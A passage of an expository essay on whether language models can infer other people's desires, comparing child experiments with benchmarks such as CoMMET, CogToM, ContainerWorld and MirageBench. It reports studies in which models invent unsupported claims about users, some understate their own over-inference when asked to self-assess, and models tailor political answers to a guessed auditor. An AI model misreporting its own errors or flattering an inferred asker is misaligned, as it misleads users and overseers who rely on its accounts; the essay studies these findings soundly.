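The ten models, which included two versions of GPT-4, did poorly on desire questions, averaging 55% in Chinese and 53% in English. The best scores were 72% in Chinese and 70% in English, from different versions of GPT-4. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the averages slightly, to 53% and 50%. These figures cover four abilities related to desire, and questions about discrepant desires account for only part of them. All ten models date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

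### Letting the model choose first

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the toddler experiment in one important way, because its questions are based on a storybook test for children. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories from the originals, and three people checked and corrected them.

In one story, Sam has a red apple and a chocolate bar at snack time. The model has to say which it likes better, and either answer counts as correct. The next message says that Sam prefers the snack the model did not choose and asks which one he will pick. This keeps the conflict between Sam's preference and the model's own choice. Tong and colleagues' food task replaces that conflict with one between roles.

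In other stories the second person likes the same thing as the first, so the set contains both matched and mismatched cases. Chen, Jiang and colleagues combine the two in a single desire score, but a model still needs to do well on both to get close to 100%, and nearly all of them did:

| | Text only | Text with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 98% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 100% |
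| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |
| People (eight volunteers) | 100% | 100% |

The percentages fit a set of 42 stories. If so, the lowest score, 93%, means three failures. A story counts as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly, so the high scores also suggest that the models named a favourite snack and rarely replied that they had none.

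These results are good evidence that models can set aside their own choice when they know someone wants something else. Even LLaMA-3.2-11B, a fairly small model from 2024, could nearly always do this. But they provide almost no evidence about whether models can infer what someone wants, because the story states what Sam likes and the model only has to work out which snack "the other" one is.

Stories that combine desires with beliefs were much harder. In one, Leo tells his mother he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is too noisy for her to hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys him a robot instead and apologizes for not getting the toy he asked for. The models got between 5% and 57% of such stories completely right, and the volunteers got 25%. Most of the models' errors came on the last question, which asks why Leo is surprised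 when he opens the bag. To answer it, a model has to realize that Leo didn't know his mother hadn't heard him. The low scores therefore don't mean that the models lost track of what Leo wanted.

CoMMET's near-perfect scores are probably due in part to its models, most of which are newer than those Tong and colleagues tested. But its desire questions are also easier. They offer two options instead of four, state the desire, and don't mention a competing taste just before asking for an answer. The scores therefore don't show that models have overcome the problem Tong and colleagues found. To measure how much each difference matters, researchers could let the model choose a snack, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues do, and then describe Sam tasting both snacks and reacting to them, as Tong and colleagues do with Ayaka. They could then give the same models a version that states Sam's preference outright.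 A model that passed only this second version would be able to act on an unusual preference only when told about it.

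## How desire tests compare with false-belief tests

Most tests of whether language models understand other people are about beliefs, especially mistaken ones. Desires need separate tests because models that do well on belief tests do not reliably infer unusual desires. Children who pass a false-belief test, by contrast, can usually pass a simple test of desires too.

### The order in which children pass

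The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a typical false-belief task. Children see Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a cupboard. The children must then say where Jill will look for it when she returns. The correct answer is the drawer, but younger children consistently say the cupboard, where the toy really is. Children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

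The false-belief task works like the mismatched condition of the broccoli test. The child has to set aside what they know about the toy, just as a toddler has to set aside their own liking for crackers. If nobody had moved the toy, a child could be right about Jill just by saying where it was, so a true belief would make a poor test.

To find out whether children learn about different mental states in a fixed order, Wellman and Liu (2004), in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, first pooled earlier comparisons and then gave seven tasks to 75 children aged from nearly three to six and a half. Five of the tasks form a scale, from easiest to hardest:

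| Task | What the child has to understand |
|---|---|
| Diverse desires | People can want different things |
| Diverse beliefs | People can believe different things about the same situation |
| Knowledge access | Someone may not know something |
| False belief | Someone may believe something untrue |
| Hidden emotion | Someone may feel one way and look another |

Hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have since shown the same order. Children in China, Japan and Singapore, however, master knowledge access before diverse beliefs. The encyclopedia links this difference to how parents talk to their children, since Chinese parents talk more about knowing and American parents more about thinking. In both sequences, children understand desires first.

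The desire task in this scale is easier than Repacholi and Gopnik's because the child doesn't have to infer what the other person wants. Success for Kids with Hearing Loss' *The Theory of Mind Scale* (2014) reprints the instructions. The experimenter introduces a toy man called Mr. Jones, shows the child drawings of a carrot and a cookie, and asks which the child would like best. The experimenter then says that Mr. Jones prefers the other one, as in CoMMET's story about Sam's snack, and asks which he will choose.

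The false-belief task may be harder partly because the child has to infer what Jill believes instead of being told. But this can't explain the whole order of difficulty, because children also find the diverse-beliefs task harder than the desire task, even though the experimenter tells them the other person's belief.

### Why desires might come first

One view is that young children understand early that something can be good from one person's point of view and bad from another's, and only later understand that people can also see the facts differently. Schünemann and colleagues describe two possible reasons. The first is that children may get more practice thinking about desires than about beliefs. If someone opens a window, we usually explain that she wanted fresh air, without adding that she believed opening the window would let air in, because everyone knows that. The second is that people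 normally expect beliefs to be true. A child has to suppress this expectation to predict that someone will look for an object where she wrongly believes it is, whereas desires don't have to match the facts.

The psychologist Josef Perner, the philosopher Johannes Roessler and others think that children come to understand both kinds of viewpoint together, at around four. On their view, younger children explain what people do by what is actually good for them, so a toddler might pass the broccoli test by thinking that broccoli is good for adults. Similarly, we can know that rotten meat is good for hyenas and bad for people without imagining how a hyena sees things. The Mr. Jones test can't settle the dispute, because Mr. Jones is an adult too. A child who picks the cookie is told that he prefers the carrot, and might pass by thinking that carrots are good for adults.

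A better test would use a desire that isn't good for the person in this sense. Psychologists first tried conflicting desires, as when two children both want to win a race, and got mixed results. Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013) found that children under about four didn't try to stop their opponents in competitive games. But when Proft and colleagues (2021) asked three-year-olds what each player wanted, the children could answer. The younger children in the earlier games may have understood what their opponents wanted but been too polite to obstruct them, or not cared about winning.

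Other experiments used "wicked" desires, such as wanting to push someone off a swing. Nicola Yuill found in 1984 that children under four expect the pusher to feel bad after succeeding, as if nobody could want to do that. But to answer a question about feelings, children must infer what the pusher wanted and then how the pusher feels about getting it. The right answer also isn't obvious, since children of about ten again expect the pusher to have some regrets.

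### The experiment with wicked wishes

Schünemann and colleagues avoided the question about feelings in their test of 61 German children aged 31 to 58 months. A puppet called Tom and a toy monkey stood on either side of a screen, so they couldn't see each other. A frog left the child and the experimenter with some things he had made. The experimenter put one of them on the table, and Tom told the child what Monkey should do with it.

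Some of Tom's wishes were harmless, such as wanting Monkey to hang the frog's necklace on a stand, and others were wicked, such as wanting Monkey to tear up the frog's painting. Monkey always did something else, such as putting the painting on a shelf. The experimenter, who had turned her back, then asked the child what Tom had wanted Monkey to do. Each child heard two wishes of each kind and also did two false-belief trials like the one with Jill's toy.

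If Perner and Roessler are right, children who fail the false-belief task should manage the harmless wishes but not the wicked ones, since tearing up the painting isn't good for anyone. Schünemann and colleagues split the children at the median age of about three years and five months. They counted a child as passing only if every usable answer was right:

| | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
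| Passed on wicked wishes | 21 of 31 | 21 of 29 |
| Passed on harmless wishes | 14 of 30 | 18 of 29 |
| Passed on false beliefs | 6 of 31 | 22 of 30 |

Among the younger children, 16 passed the wicked-wish tests but failed the false-belief tests, and only one did the reverse. Across the whole sample, children who did well on false beliefs were not significantly better at wicked wishes, especially after accounting for age. Both results count against the view that the two abilities develop together.

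The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the children only had to repeat Tom's wish, whereas in the false-belief task they had to predict where someone would look. Schünemann and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that repeating what someone thinks can also be hard. Until about four, children typically fail to repeat a belief that an adult has just told them someone holds and shown them is false. But the researchers used that task only in a pilot study, so we can't compare how these 61 children did on it with how they did on wishes.

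It is also odd that the younger children did better with wicked wishes than with harmless ones. Schünemann and colleagues say this may be due to chance, or to the wicked scenes being more striking. If tearing up a painting is easier to remember, some of the 21 passes may reflect memory. I think the experiment is good evidence that many three-year-olds can keep track of a person's desire even when it can't be explained by what is good for that person. It doesn't show whether they could have worked out the desire from Tom's behaviour.

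### Could a model pass in the same shallow way?

Language models are exposed to far more information than any toddler about which kinds of people like which things. Suppose a story describes Anna, a nutritionist, smiling at a plate of broccoli, and a model has to choose what to give her. The model could ignore the smile and choose broccoli because of her job. That approach would work for Anna and many other nutritionists, but not for one who can't stand broccoli. ToMBench's question about a quiet librarian who likes reading, described earlier, has the same weakness.

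One solution is to keep the clues but change the group the person belongs to. The story could be about a five-year-old who smiles at broccoli, or a nutritionist who grimaces at it. Another solution is to put two nutritionists with opposite tastes in the same story, so the model can tell them apart only by what they did.

Wicked desires would be less useful for testing a model than for testing a child. Stories are full of villains, so a model might predict that a character who has already done something nasty will want something else nasty. A chatbot might also refuse to help with a wicked desire that it had correctly inferred.

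False-belief tests can have the same problem. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine that Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because people keep forks there.

### How false-belief tests came to dominate

In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, which led psychologists to ask when children develop one. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a false-belief task in 1983. A 1985 version about two characters called Sally and Anne became so well known that many people equated passing it with having a theory of mind.

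Hu and colleagues think this is a mistake, and illustrate why with a test of whether animals recognize themselves in a mirror. An animal passes if it touches a red dot on its forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, but this wouldn't show that the robot recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for animals.

Researchers were giving written false-belief tasks to language models by 2019. The best-known results came from Michal Kosinski, who tested 11 models. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. Kosinski suggested that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tasks had never measured it.

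Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. Models that had passed the original still said she would believe the bag contained chocolate. Adding this version is like adding a matched condition after testing a child only in the mismatched one. A model that has learned to expect a mistaken character in such stories will pass the original and fail when the character is right.

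However, Hu and colleagues point out that altered stories can be hard for other reasons. For example, a model might not connect the word "transparent" with being able to see inside. A later experiment found that people also do worse on altered versions, although models do much worse still. If a company trains its model on published test questions, the model may also pass them without getting any better at reasoning about beliefs.

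### What newer tests of belief have found

The largest recent comparison covers only modest models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 12 stories in which one character moves another's belongings, with or without the owner present. Varying the wording and order brought the total to 192 passages. Each ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the", and they compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations.

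Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, and 613 people who each answered one question averaged 82.7%. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues left out the leading companies' closed models, so we can learn little from the results about the best systems of late 2026. Those systems do much better than older ones, but GPT-5.5 and three other recent models still did worse than people on the stricter test mentioned earlier.

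Trott and colleagues also found that people and most of the models were more likely to pick the old location when the sentence said that John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said that he "looks for" it there. The word "thinks" may hint that John is wrong, which helps when he is wrong but hurts when he isn't. Following that hint would therefore raise a model's score on a test with only false beliefs.

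### How rarely anyone tests for discrepant desires

Tong and colleagues compared their benchmark, CogToM, with 11 earlier ones and listed which abilities each covers. Their table shows how much more attention beliefs have received:

| Ability | Earlier benchmarks that cover it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about where something is | 9 |
| False beliefs about what is inside something | 9 |
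| Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 7 |
| How desires affect actions and emotions | 3 |
| Different people having discrepant desires | 2 |
| One person having several desires | 2 |
| Actions that contradict a stated desire | 2 |

The two that cover discrepant desires are ToMBench and NegotiationToM, a set of negotiation dialogues. Tong and colleagues had an interest in showing gaps that CogToM fills, and newer benchmarks such as CoMMET have since added desire questions. Still, the imbalance is large, and it remains in CogToM, which has 228 questions about discrepant desires (2.7% of the total) and 1,748 in its belief tasks. Half of the 228 are about how to persuade someone who wants something different. In one, a girl wants to go to an amusement park, but her father says it will be noisy. The right answer is to show him that the park has reduced the noise. The model doesn't have to infer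 his objection because he has already stated it.

If models learned these abilities in the same order as children, we could assume that a model that passes false-belief tests can also handle desires, and the lack of desire tests would matter less. Tong and colleagues checked this by ordering six of their tasks by the age at which children master them, from the food task to recognizing hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat generally did better on the tasks that children master later, scoring 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% in that order.

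Tong and colleagues found this kind of reversal in many models. GPT-5.1, a leading model when they tested it, scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about how people's knowledge and actions depend on what they see. The researchers suggest that models reproduce patterns from text instead of developing through perception and experience, as children do.

I think that explanation goes further than the scores justify. A toddler sees a disgusted face and hands over some food, but a model reads a paragraph and chooses between four options. Changing the format can make a task harder or easier, and the hidden-emotion questions may be closer to what people write about. It is safer to conclude that a good score on a false-belief test doesn't show whether a model can handle an unusual preference, such as liking broccoli.

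### Jason, the box and the basket

A score on a set of stories also doesn't show whether a model combines beliefs and desires systematically. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* using ContainerWorld, a setting they made simple enough to list every possible case.

GPT-4o had to say which of two containers Jason, a character in a story, would open. Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes apples, oranges or both.

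The test combines nine sets of beliefs, three of tastes and nine of actual contents, for a total of 243 cases. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a rule-based model of human reasoning. According to this model, Jason takes the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes. He can't see what the containers really hold, so only the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes affect his choice, and he crosses the room to the basket in only four of them.

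GPT-4o's answers agreed with the human-like model more than with simpler versions that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. But Jason opens the box in 23 of the 27 combinations, so a model that always answered "box" would have scored 85%. Muchovej and colleagues reply that GPT-4o correctly answered "basket" in some cases, and that its answers matched the human-like model better than they matched a rule of always choosing the box. Even so, only 36 of the 243 cases test whether the model can detect that Jason has a reason to walk, and a separate score for those would be more informative.

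### The same problem at a film festival

Muchovej and colleagues then translated every case into a new setting, MovieWorld. The character is at a film festival and can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both, and lasts two hours. The early film corresponds to the box, the late film to the basket, and waiting to walking.

A model that understood the problem in general terms should answer the same way in both settings. GPT-4o agreed with the human-like model less often in MovieWorld, and its predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the settings are equivalent only in their logic. Someone might walk 50 steps for an orange and still not want to wait another 85 minutes for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately didn't use people's answers as the standard, so we don't know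 how closely people's predictions would match across the two settings.

GPT-4o also had to infer what the character believed or wanted from what he did. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly similar in the two settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about desires were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18. When it had to infer both at once, the correlation was 0.39.

The result for desires looks bad, but many of the questions had no good answer. The human-like model's rule shows what Jason's choice can reveal about his tastes:

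| What Jason believes | If he goes to the basket | If he opens the box |
|---|---|---|
| The box holds only one fruit and the basket holds the other, alone or with the first (4 of 9 combinations) | He dislikes the fruit in the box | He likes the fruit in the box and may like the other too |
| Anything else (5 of 9 combinations) | The rule never predicts this | This says nothing about his tastes |

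GPT-4o had to infer desires for all 162 combinations of beliefs, actual contents and actions. The bottom row applies to 90 of them, in which Jason's choice either was uninformative or made no sense. In those cases, a model can only rely on what it expects people to like. It may expect a man to prefer action films to romances but have no such expectation about apples and oranges. Its answers would then differ between the settings because of a stereotype, even if it reasoned about actions the same way in both.

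The last test was whether GPT-4o's forward and backward reasoning fitted together. By Bayes' rule, its predictions of what Jason will do imply what it should conclude from what he does:

P(desire | action, belief) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire).

Suppose Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. A model gives a probability of 0.9 that he will go to the basket if he likes only oranges, 0.2 if he likes both and 0.05 if he likes only apples. If these tastes are equally common and he goes to the basket, the model should give a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.05) ≈ 78% that he likes only oranges. If it gives a very different figure when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

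GPT-4o's inferences didn't match its own predictions in this way. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, in which they gave GPT-4o the belief or desire it had inferred and tested whether it would predict the action it had just explained. It failed often enough that they judged it inconsistent in both settings. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than that they are not perfectly consistent.

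The researchers ran these tests in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They expect other models to have the same problem but tested only this one, so the experiment's method is now more useful than its result. To pass, a model would have to handle cases it is unlikely to have seen in a textbook.

### An unusual desire or a mistake?

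Jason's case is easy to interpret because the question states what he believes. In real life, an odd choice can come from an unusual desire or a mistaken belief.

Suppose that a colleague has swapped the labels on two lunchboxes, so that the one marked "crackers" holds broccoli. What Anna opens depends both on what she wants and on whether she knows about the swap:

| | Anna believes the labels | Anna knows about the swap |
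|---|---|---|
| She wants crackers | Opens "crackers" | Opens "broccoli" |
| She wants broccoli | Opens "broccoli" | Opens "crackers" |

If Anna opens the box marked "crackers" and so ends up with broccoli, she may have wanted broccoli all along, or she may have trusted the label. Say that 7% of people prefer broccoli, as before, and that Anna knows about the swap with probability *k*, whatever her taste. The probability that she wanted broccoli is then

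0.07*k* / (0.07*k* + 0.93(1 − *k*)).

If *k* is 0.5, this comes to 7%, so we learn nothing about her taste from her choice. It rises to 40% if *k* is 0.9 and to 88% if *k* is 0.99. Even someone who is 90% sure that Anna knows about the swap should think she more likely wanted crackers and made a mistake.

This makes unusual desires easy to explain away. A travel assistant that sees someone choose a nineteen-hour layover may reasonably suspect that they missed the direct flight. It can check by pointing that flight out. If the traveller still chooses the layover, they are no longer choosing it because they missed the direct flight, and an assistant that keeps offering that flight is ignoring the evidence.

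A test can separate the two explanations in similar ways. The story could show Anna watching her colleague swap the labels, so that opening the box marked "crackers" shows that she wants broccoli. Or it could describe what she does after seeing what is inside. If she closes the box and opens the other one, she probably opened the first one by mistake.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians to show that habits can also help distinguish what someone likes from what they believe. Each pedestrian has fixed tastes but may wrongly believe that some of the 24 places they could visit are closed. A neural network, though not a language model, was trained to infer both the tastes and the beliefs from the pedestrians' routes. It compares ten walks that show a pedestrian's usual habits with five recent ones. If a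 pedestrian used to visit a café often and has recently stopped, they may think it has closed. This inference works well in the simulation because tastes there never change, but a real person may have stopped going because they no longer like coffee.

ContainerWorld varies beliefs and desires independently, but wanting apples or oranges is not unusual. A version with crackers and broccoli could ask separately what Anna wants and what she thinks is in each box. A model that assumes Anna shares the majority's taste would answer that she had mistaken the broccoli for crackers, even when she had watched the swap in the story. This error would be recognizable because a model that had merely lost track of who saw the swap would make as many mistakes about people who wanted crackers as about people who wanted broccoli.

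## Guessing from the model's own preferences or from stereotypes

Suppose a model has to pick a birthday present for someone it knows almost nothing about. It could suggest what it tends to choose itself, or what it associates with people of that job, age or country. Either guess may be right, but both are likely to fail someone whose wishes are unusual. The remedies differ, because a model that projects its own preferences has to learn that users are not like it, whereas one that relies on stereotypes has to learn that users are not all like their group. So far, there is much better evidence about stereotyping than about projection.

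### The false consensus effect

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 with short stories that each ended in a choice. In one, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three who share a grade. People who preferred to write alone guessed that 67.4% of others would choose to write alone, while people who preferred a team guessed 45.9%. The size of the effect is the difference between these guesses, 21.5 percentage points.

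Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four of the stories to language models. Each model played 40 undergraduates, half of them Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women. The method needs people on both sides of every choice, and the models didn't provide them. GPT-4, for example, chose to write alone as all 40 students. So the researchers told the model which option its character had chosen and then asked how many people would agree. The table gives the effect in percentage points:

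| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper alone or in a team | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign or refuse at a supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay or contest a traffic fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

The average effect was about 8 points for GPT-4 and Llama 2 and 14 for Claude 3 and Mixtral, compared with 19 for people. But every model showed almost no effect on one story and at least as large an effect as people on another. Some of the numbers also look like default answers that don't depend on the story. If a model always estimates that 60% of people would side with its character, the effect is exactly 20 points. Claude 3's answers about the term paper and GPT-4's about space research averaged exactly 60% and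 40%, which fits this pattern.

Because Choi and colleagues supplied the choice, they mostly measured whether a model's estimate follows a choice written in its prompt. They report that the effect also appeared when models chose freely, in cases where those choices were split. But when the prompt for the supermarket story included an argument against the character's choice, the effect reversed in all four models, reaching −9.5 for GPT-4 and −33.0 for Mixtral. This looks more like suggestibility than projection of a stable preference.

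The models are also long out of date, and the questions were about the general public rather than about a particular person. Someone can overestimate how many people like crackers and still see that Anna prefers broccoli.

### Do models have preferences to project?

A model can only project preferences that it has. In August 2026, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues published good evidence in *AI Revealed Preferences* that models have stable preferences, meaning that they are disposed to choose some things over others. The researchers take no position on whether models feel anything.

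The researchers offered 20 models from ten companies a choice between two tasks, and each model then had to start the one it picked. In one experiment, the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from Quora. The researchers wrote the rest by working backwards from what models produce when told to write whatever they like, which is usually abstract reflection. Nearly every model liked these invented questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept. All 20 tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements. A model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite about 97% of the time.

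The models also had similar preferences, with a correlation of 0.79 between a typical pair's rankings of question types. If models do project their preferences onto users, switching to another company's model may not help much, since the new one would tend to make the same mistakes. More capable models were also more consistent, and less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. However, six of the 20 models had a strong tendency to pick an option because of its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues corrected for this when they calculated how much each model liked each type of question.

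These preferences are about what work to do, and the experiments didn't test what the models infer about users. A model that prefers explaining a concept to recommending a toaster may still correctly infer that the person asking wants a toaster.

Some evidence suggests that models can represent preferences opposed to their own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from a model's internal activity. The researchers fitted the probe to the tasks a model prefers as its usual assistant self, but it also helped predict the preferences of characters the model was playing, including characters who liked what the assistant disliked. Playing a character is different from predicting a user, though, because the model is given the character and doesn't have to infer it from clues.

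Models also tend not to stay in such roles. According to research reviewed in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), models that play the user in a conversation write long, polite, explanatory messages, as an assistant would. These models fail to imitate how users talk, but they might still correctly predict what users want.

### An experiment to test for projection

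No published study seems to have measured a model's preferences and then tested whether it can predict the choices of someone with the opposite preferences. CoMMET, described earlier, comes close. The model first chooses a snack, but it is then told that Sam likes the other one, so it doesn't have to infer Sam's preference.

It would start with pairs of ordinary things, such as a documentary and a thriller. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) has a useful method for measuring a model's leanings, which its authors applied to shares. They gave the model equally strong evidence for buying and selling a share, asked for a decision ten times with the evidence in different orders, and calculated

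preference score = |times it chose to buy − times it chose to sell| / 10.

Nine decisions to buy and one to sell give a score of 0.8. A test of projection would drop the absolute value so that the score shows which option the model prefers as well as how strongly. The test should also require the model to use its choice, for example by writing a review of the film, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

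What looks like a model's own preference may be a guess about the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models had to say which answer to a political question an unidentified asker would prefer, and they named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. If a model picks the documentary to please an imagined documentary lover, its choice will match its predictions about strangers even if it isn't projecting its own preference. The experimenters could vary who seems to be asking and keep only the pairs on which the model's choice stays the same.

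They would also need to survey people about the same pairs, to tell the model's preference apart from the majority's. Then, in a new conversation, the model would read about things Anna has chosen before and predict her next choice. In half the cases she would share the model's preference, and in the other half she would have the opposite one. For each amount of evidence, the experimenters could fit the formula

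log-odds that the model predicts A = *a* + *b* × *m* + *c* × *s* + *d* × *e*,

where *m* is how strongly the model itself prefers A to B, *s* is how strongly the majority does, and *e* is how strongly Anna's past choices point to A. All three are negative when they favour B. A positive *b* would mean that the model leans towards its own preference even after allowing for the majority's. If *b* is close to zero and *c* is large, the model is following the majority. A *b* that stays large after four clear clues would be the mistake the 14-month-olds seemed to make with the crackers.

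Even a positive *b* could have another cause. Training on the same text might have led the model both to predict that people who resemble Anna like documentaries and to choose documentaries itself. To rule this out, researchers could train two copies of one model to have opposite preferences and see whether their predictions about Anna diverge.

### What models add to three facts

The main evidence about stereotypes comes from *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), which introduces MirageBench, a test of how much models make up about their users. The test has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees only three remarks by each user, which usually reveal the user's job and a hobby or two.

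Fifty of the users fit the usual expectations of their job or group, 50 go against them, and 50 do neither. Derek, who is in the second group, is a kindergarten teacher who knits, lifts weights competitively and listens to death metal. The model is told that one of his students has just learned to tie their shoes, that he has knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and that he has deadlifted 500 pounds.

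Twelve models then did six tasks for each user. They wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in a new city, chose a $100 birthday present, described the user's home and said what stresses the user most. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, picked out 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four types:

| Type of claim | Example | Average share |
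|---|---|---|
| Restates what the user said | A user who had an amazing time rock climbing enjoys it | 25.9% |
| Takes one common-sense step | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Relies on a stereotype | A software engineer's flat has a modern, functional design | 10.5% |
| Has no basis | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two types over-inference. Together they make up 41.6% of claims, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

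These rates depend heavily on the task, ranging from 27.0% for the birthday present to 57.8% for the description of the user's home, which nobody could write from three remarks without making things up. The prompt also told the models to be specific and personalized. So the 41.6% doesn't measure how often models make things up in ordinary conversation. It also doesn't measure how often they are wrong, because a guess that happens to match the hidden profile still counts as over-inference.

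The models invented details about three times as often as they stereotyped. In the letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims were unfounded and 7.8% were based on stereotypes. The models praised the user's leadership because such letters usually do. A model that knows little about someone can therefore rely on what that kind of text usually contains, as well as on its own preferences or a stereotype.

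### Fewer unsupported claims about unusual people

We might expect models to make more unsupported claims about people like Derek, but all 12 made fewer:

| Users | Claims that rely on stereotypes | Claims with no basis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit expectations | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neither | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defy expectations | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

Sun and colleagues take the difference as evidence that stereotypes cause some of the over-inference, and stereotyped claims do account for about two thirds of it. Few stereotypes fit a man who teaches small children and deadlifts 500 pounds, so the model has fewer to draw on. But unusual remarks may also give a model more to write about. If it uses Derek's scarf and deadlift in a dating profile, it has less space to fill with guesses.

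This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models were less accurate when a user's preferences went against a stereotype. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the model's answer suited the user, while Sun and colleagues measured whether the model had grounds for what it wrote. A model could stereotype unusual people less often and still get more wrong about them. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that 60% of stereotyped claims are true of people who fit expectations, but only 20% are true of people who defy them. Then about five of every 100 claims about the first group would be false stereotypes, compared with about six of every 100 about the second. Sun and colleagues could find out the real percentages, because Claude also checked the claims against the users' full profiles.

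MirageBench suggests that models respond to unusual facts when those facts are clearly visible, but it doesn't show that they serve unusual users better.

### Whether models notice what they have made up

After each task, Sun and colleagues asked the model to list the claims it had just made and sort them into the same four types. Nine of the 12 models reported an over-inference rate that was higher than Claude's figure or less than five percentage points below it. GPT-5.5, for example, reported 46.4%, compared with Claude's 38.5%. The clearest exceptions were two small models, Qwen3-8B, which reported 13.0% where Claude found 48.7%, and GPT-4o-mini, which reported 20.1% where Claude found 45.1%.

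Sun and colleagues emphasize that models whose self-reports showed the least over-inference tended to over-infer the most, with a rank correlation of −0.60. This result is weak, since with only 12 models the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.90 to slightly above zero, and the estimate shrinks to about −0.33 without Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. It is still a good reason not to choose a model based on how few mistakes it reports.

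A model's reports are more useful for comparing its own responses with each other. When Claude rated one response worse than the model's median and another better, the model's self-assessments put the two in the right order 58% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Qwen3.6-plus, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was at least 75% for nine of the 12 models.

Models also guessed much less when Sun and colleagues asked them what they could reasonably infer from the three remarks. Claude judged only 0.7–4.6% of those inferences to be unsupported. So the models can often distinguish a guess from a fact when asked to, but they don't do so when writing a dating profile. A developer could probably fix this by having the model check each claim before saving it to the user's profile.

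Without such a check, early guesses can pile up. In a small trial with two users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. It recorded one user as having an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that note after the user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, so some growth was expected. But a guess that stays in the notes will look like evidence to the model the next time it reads them.

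### Describing a person by their group

Developers often personalize a model by giving it a short profile of the user, such as their age, education and job. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether this helps models predict what individuals value. The study took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and had seven models answer 55 of the survey's questions. The models answered once with no information about the person, once with a demographic profile, and once after reading a conversation in which the person asked for advice about a career or investments.

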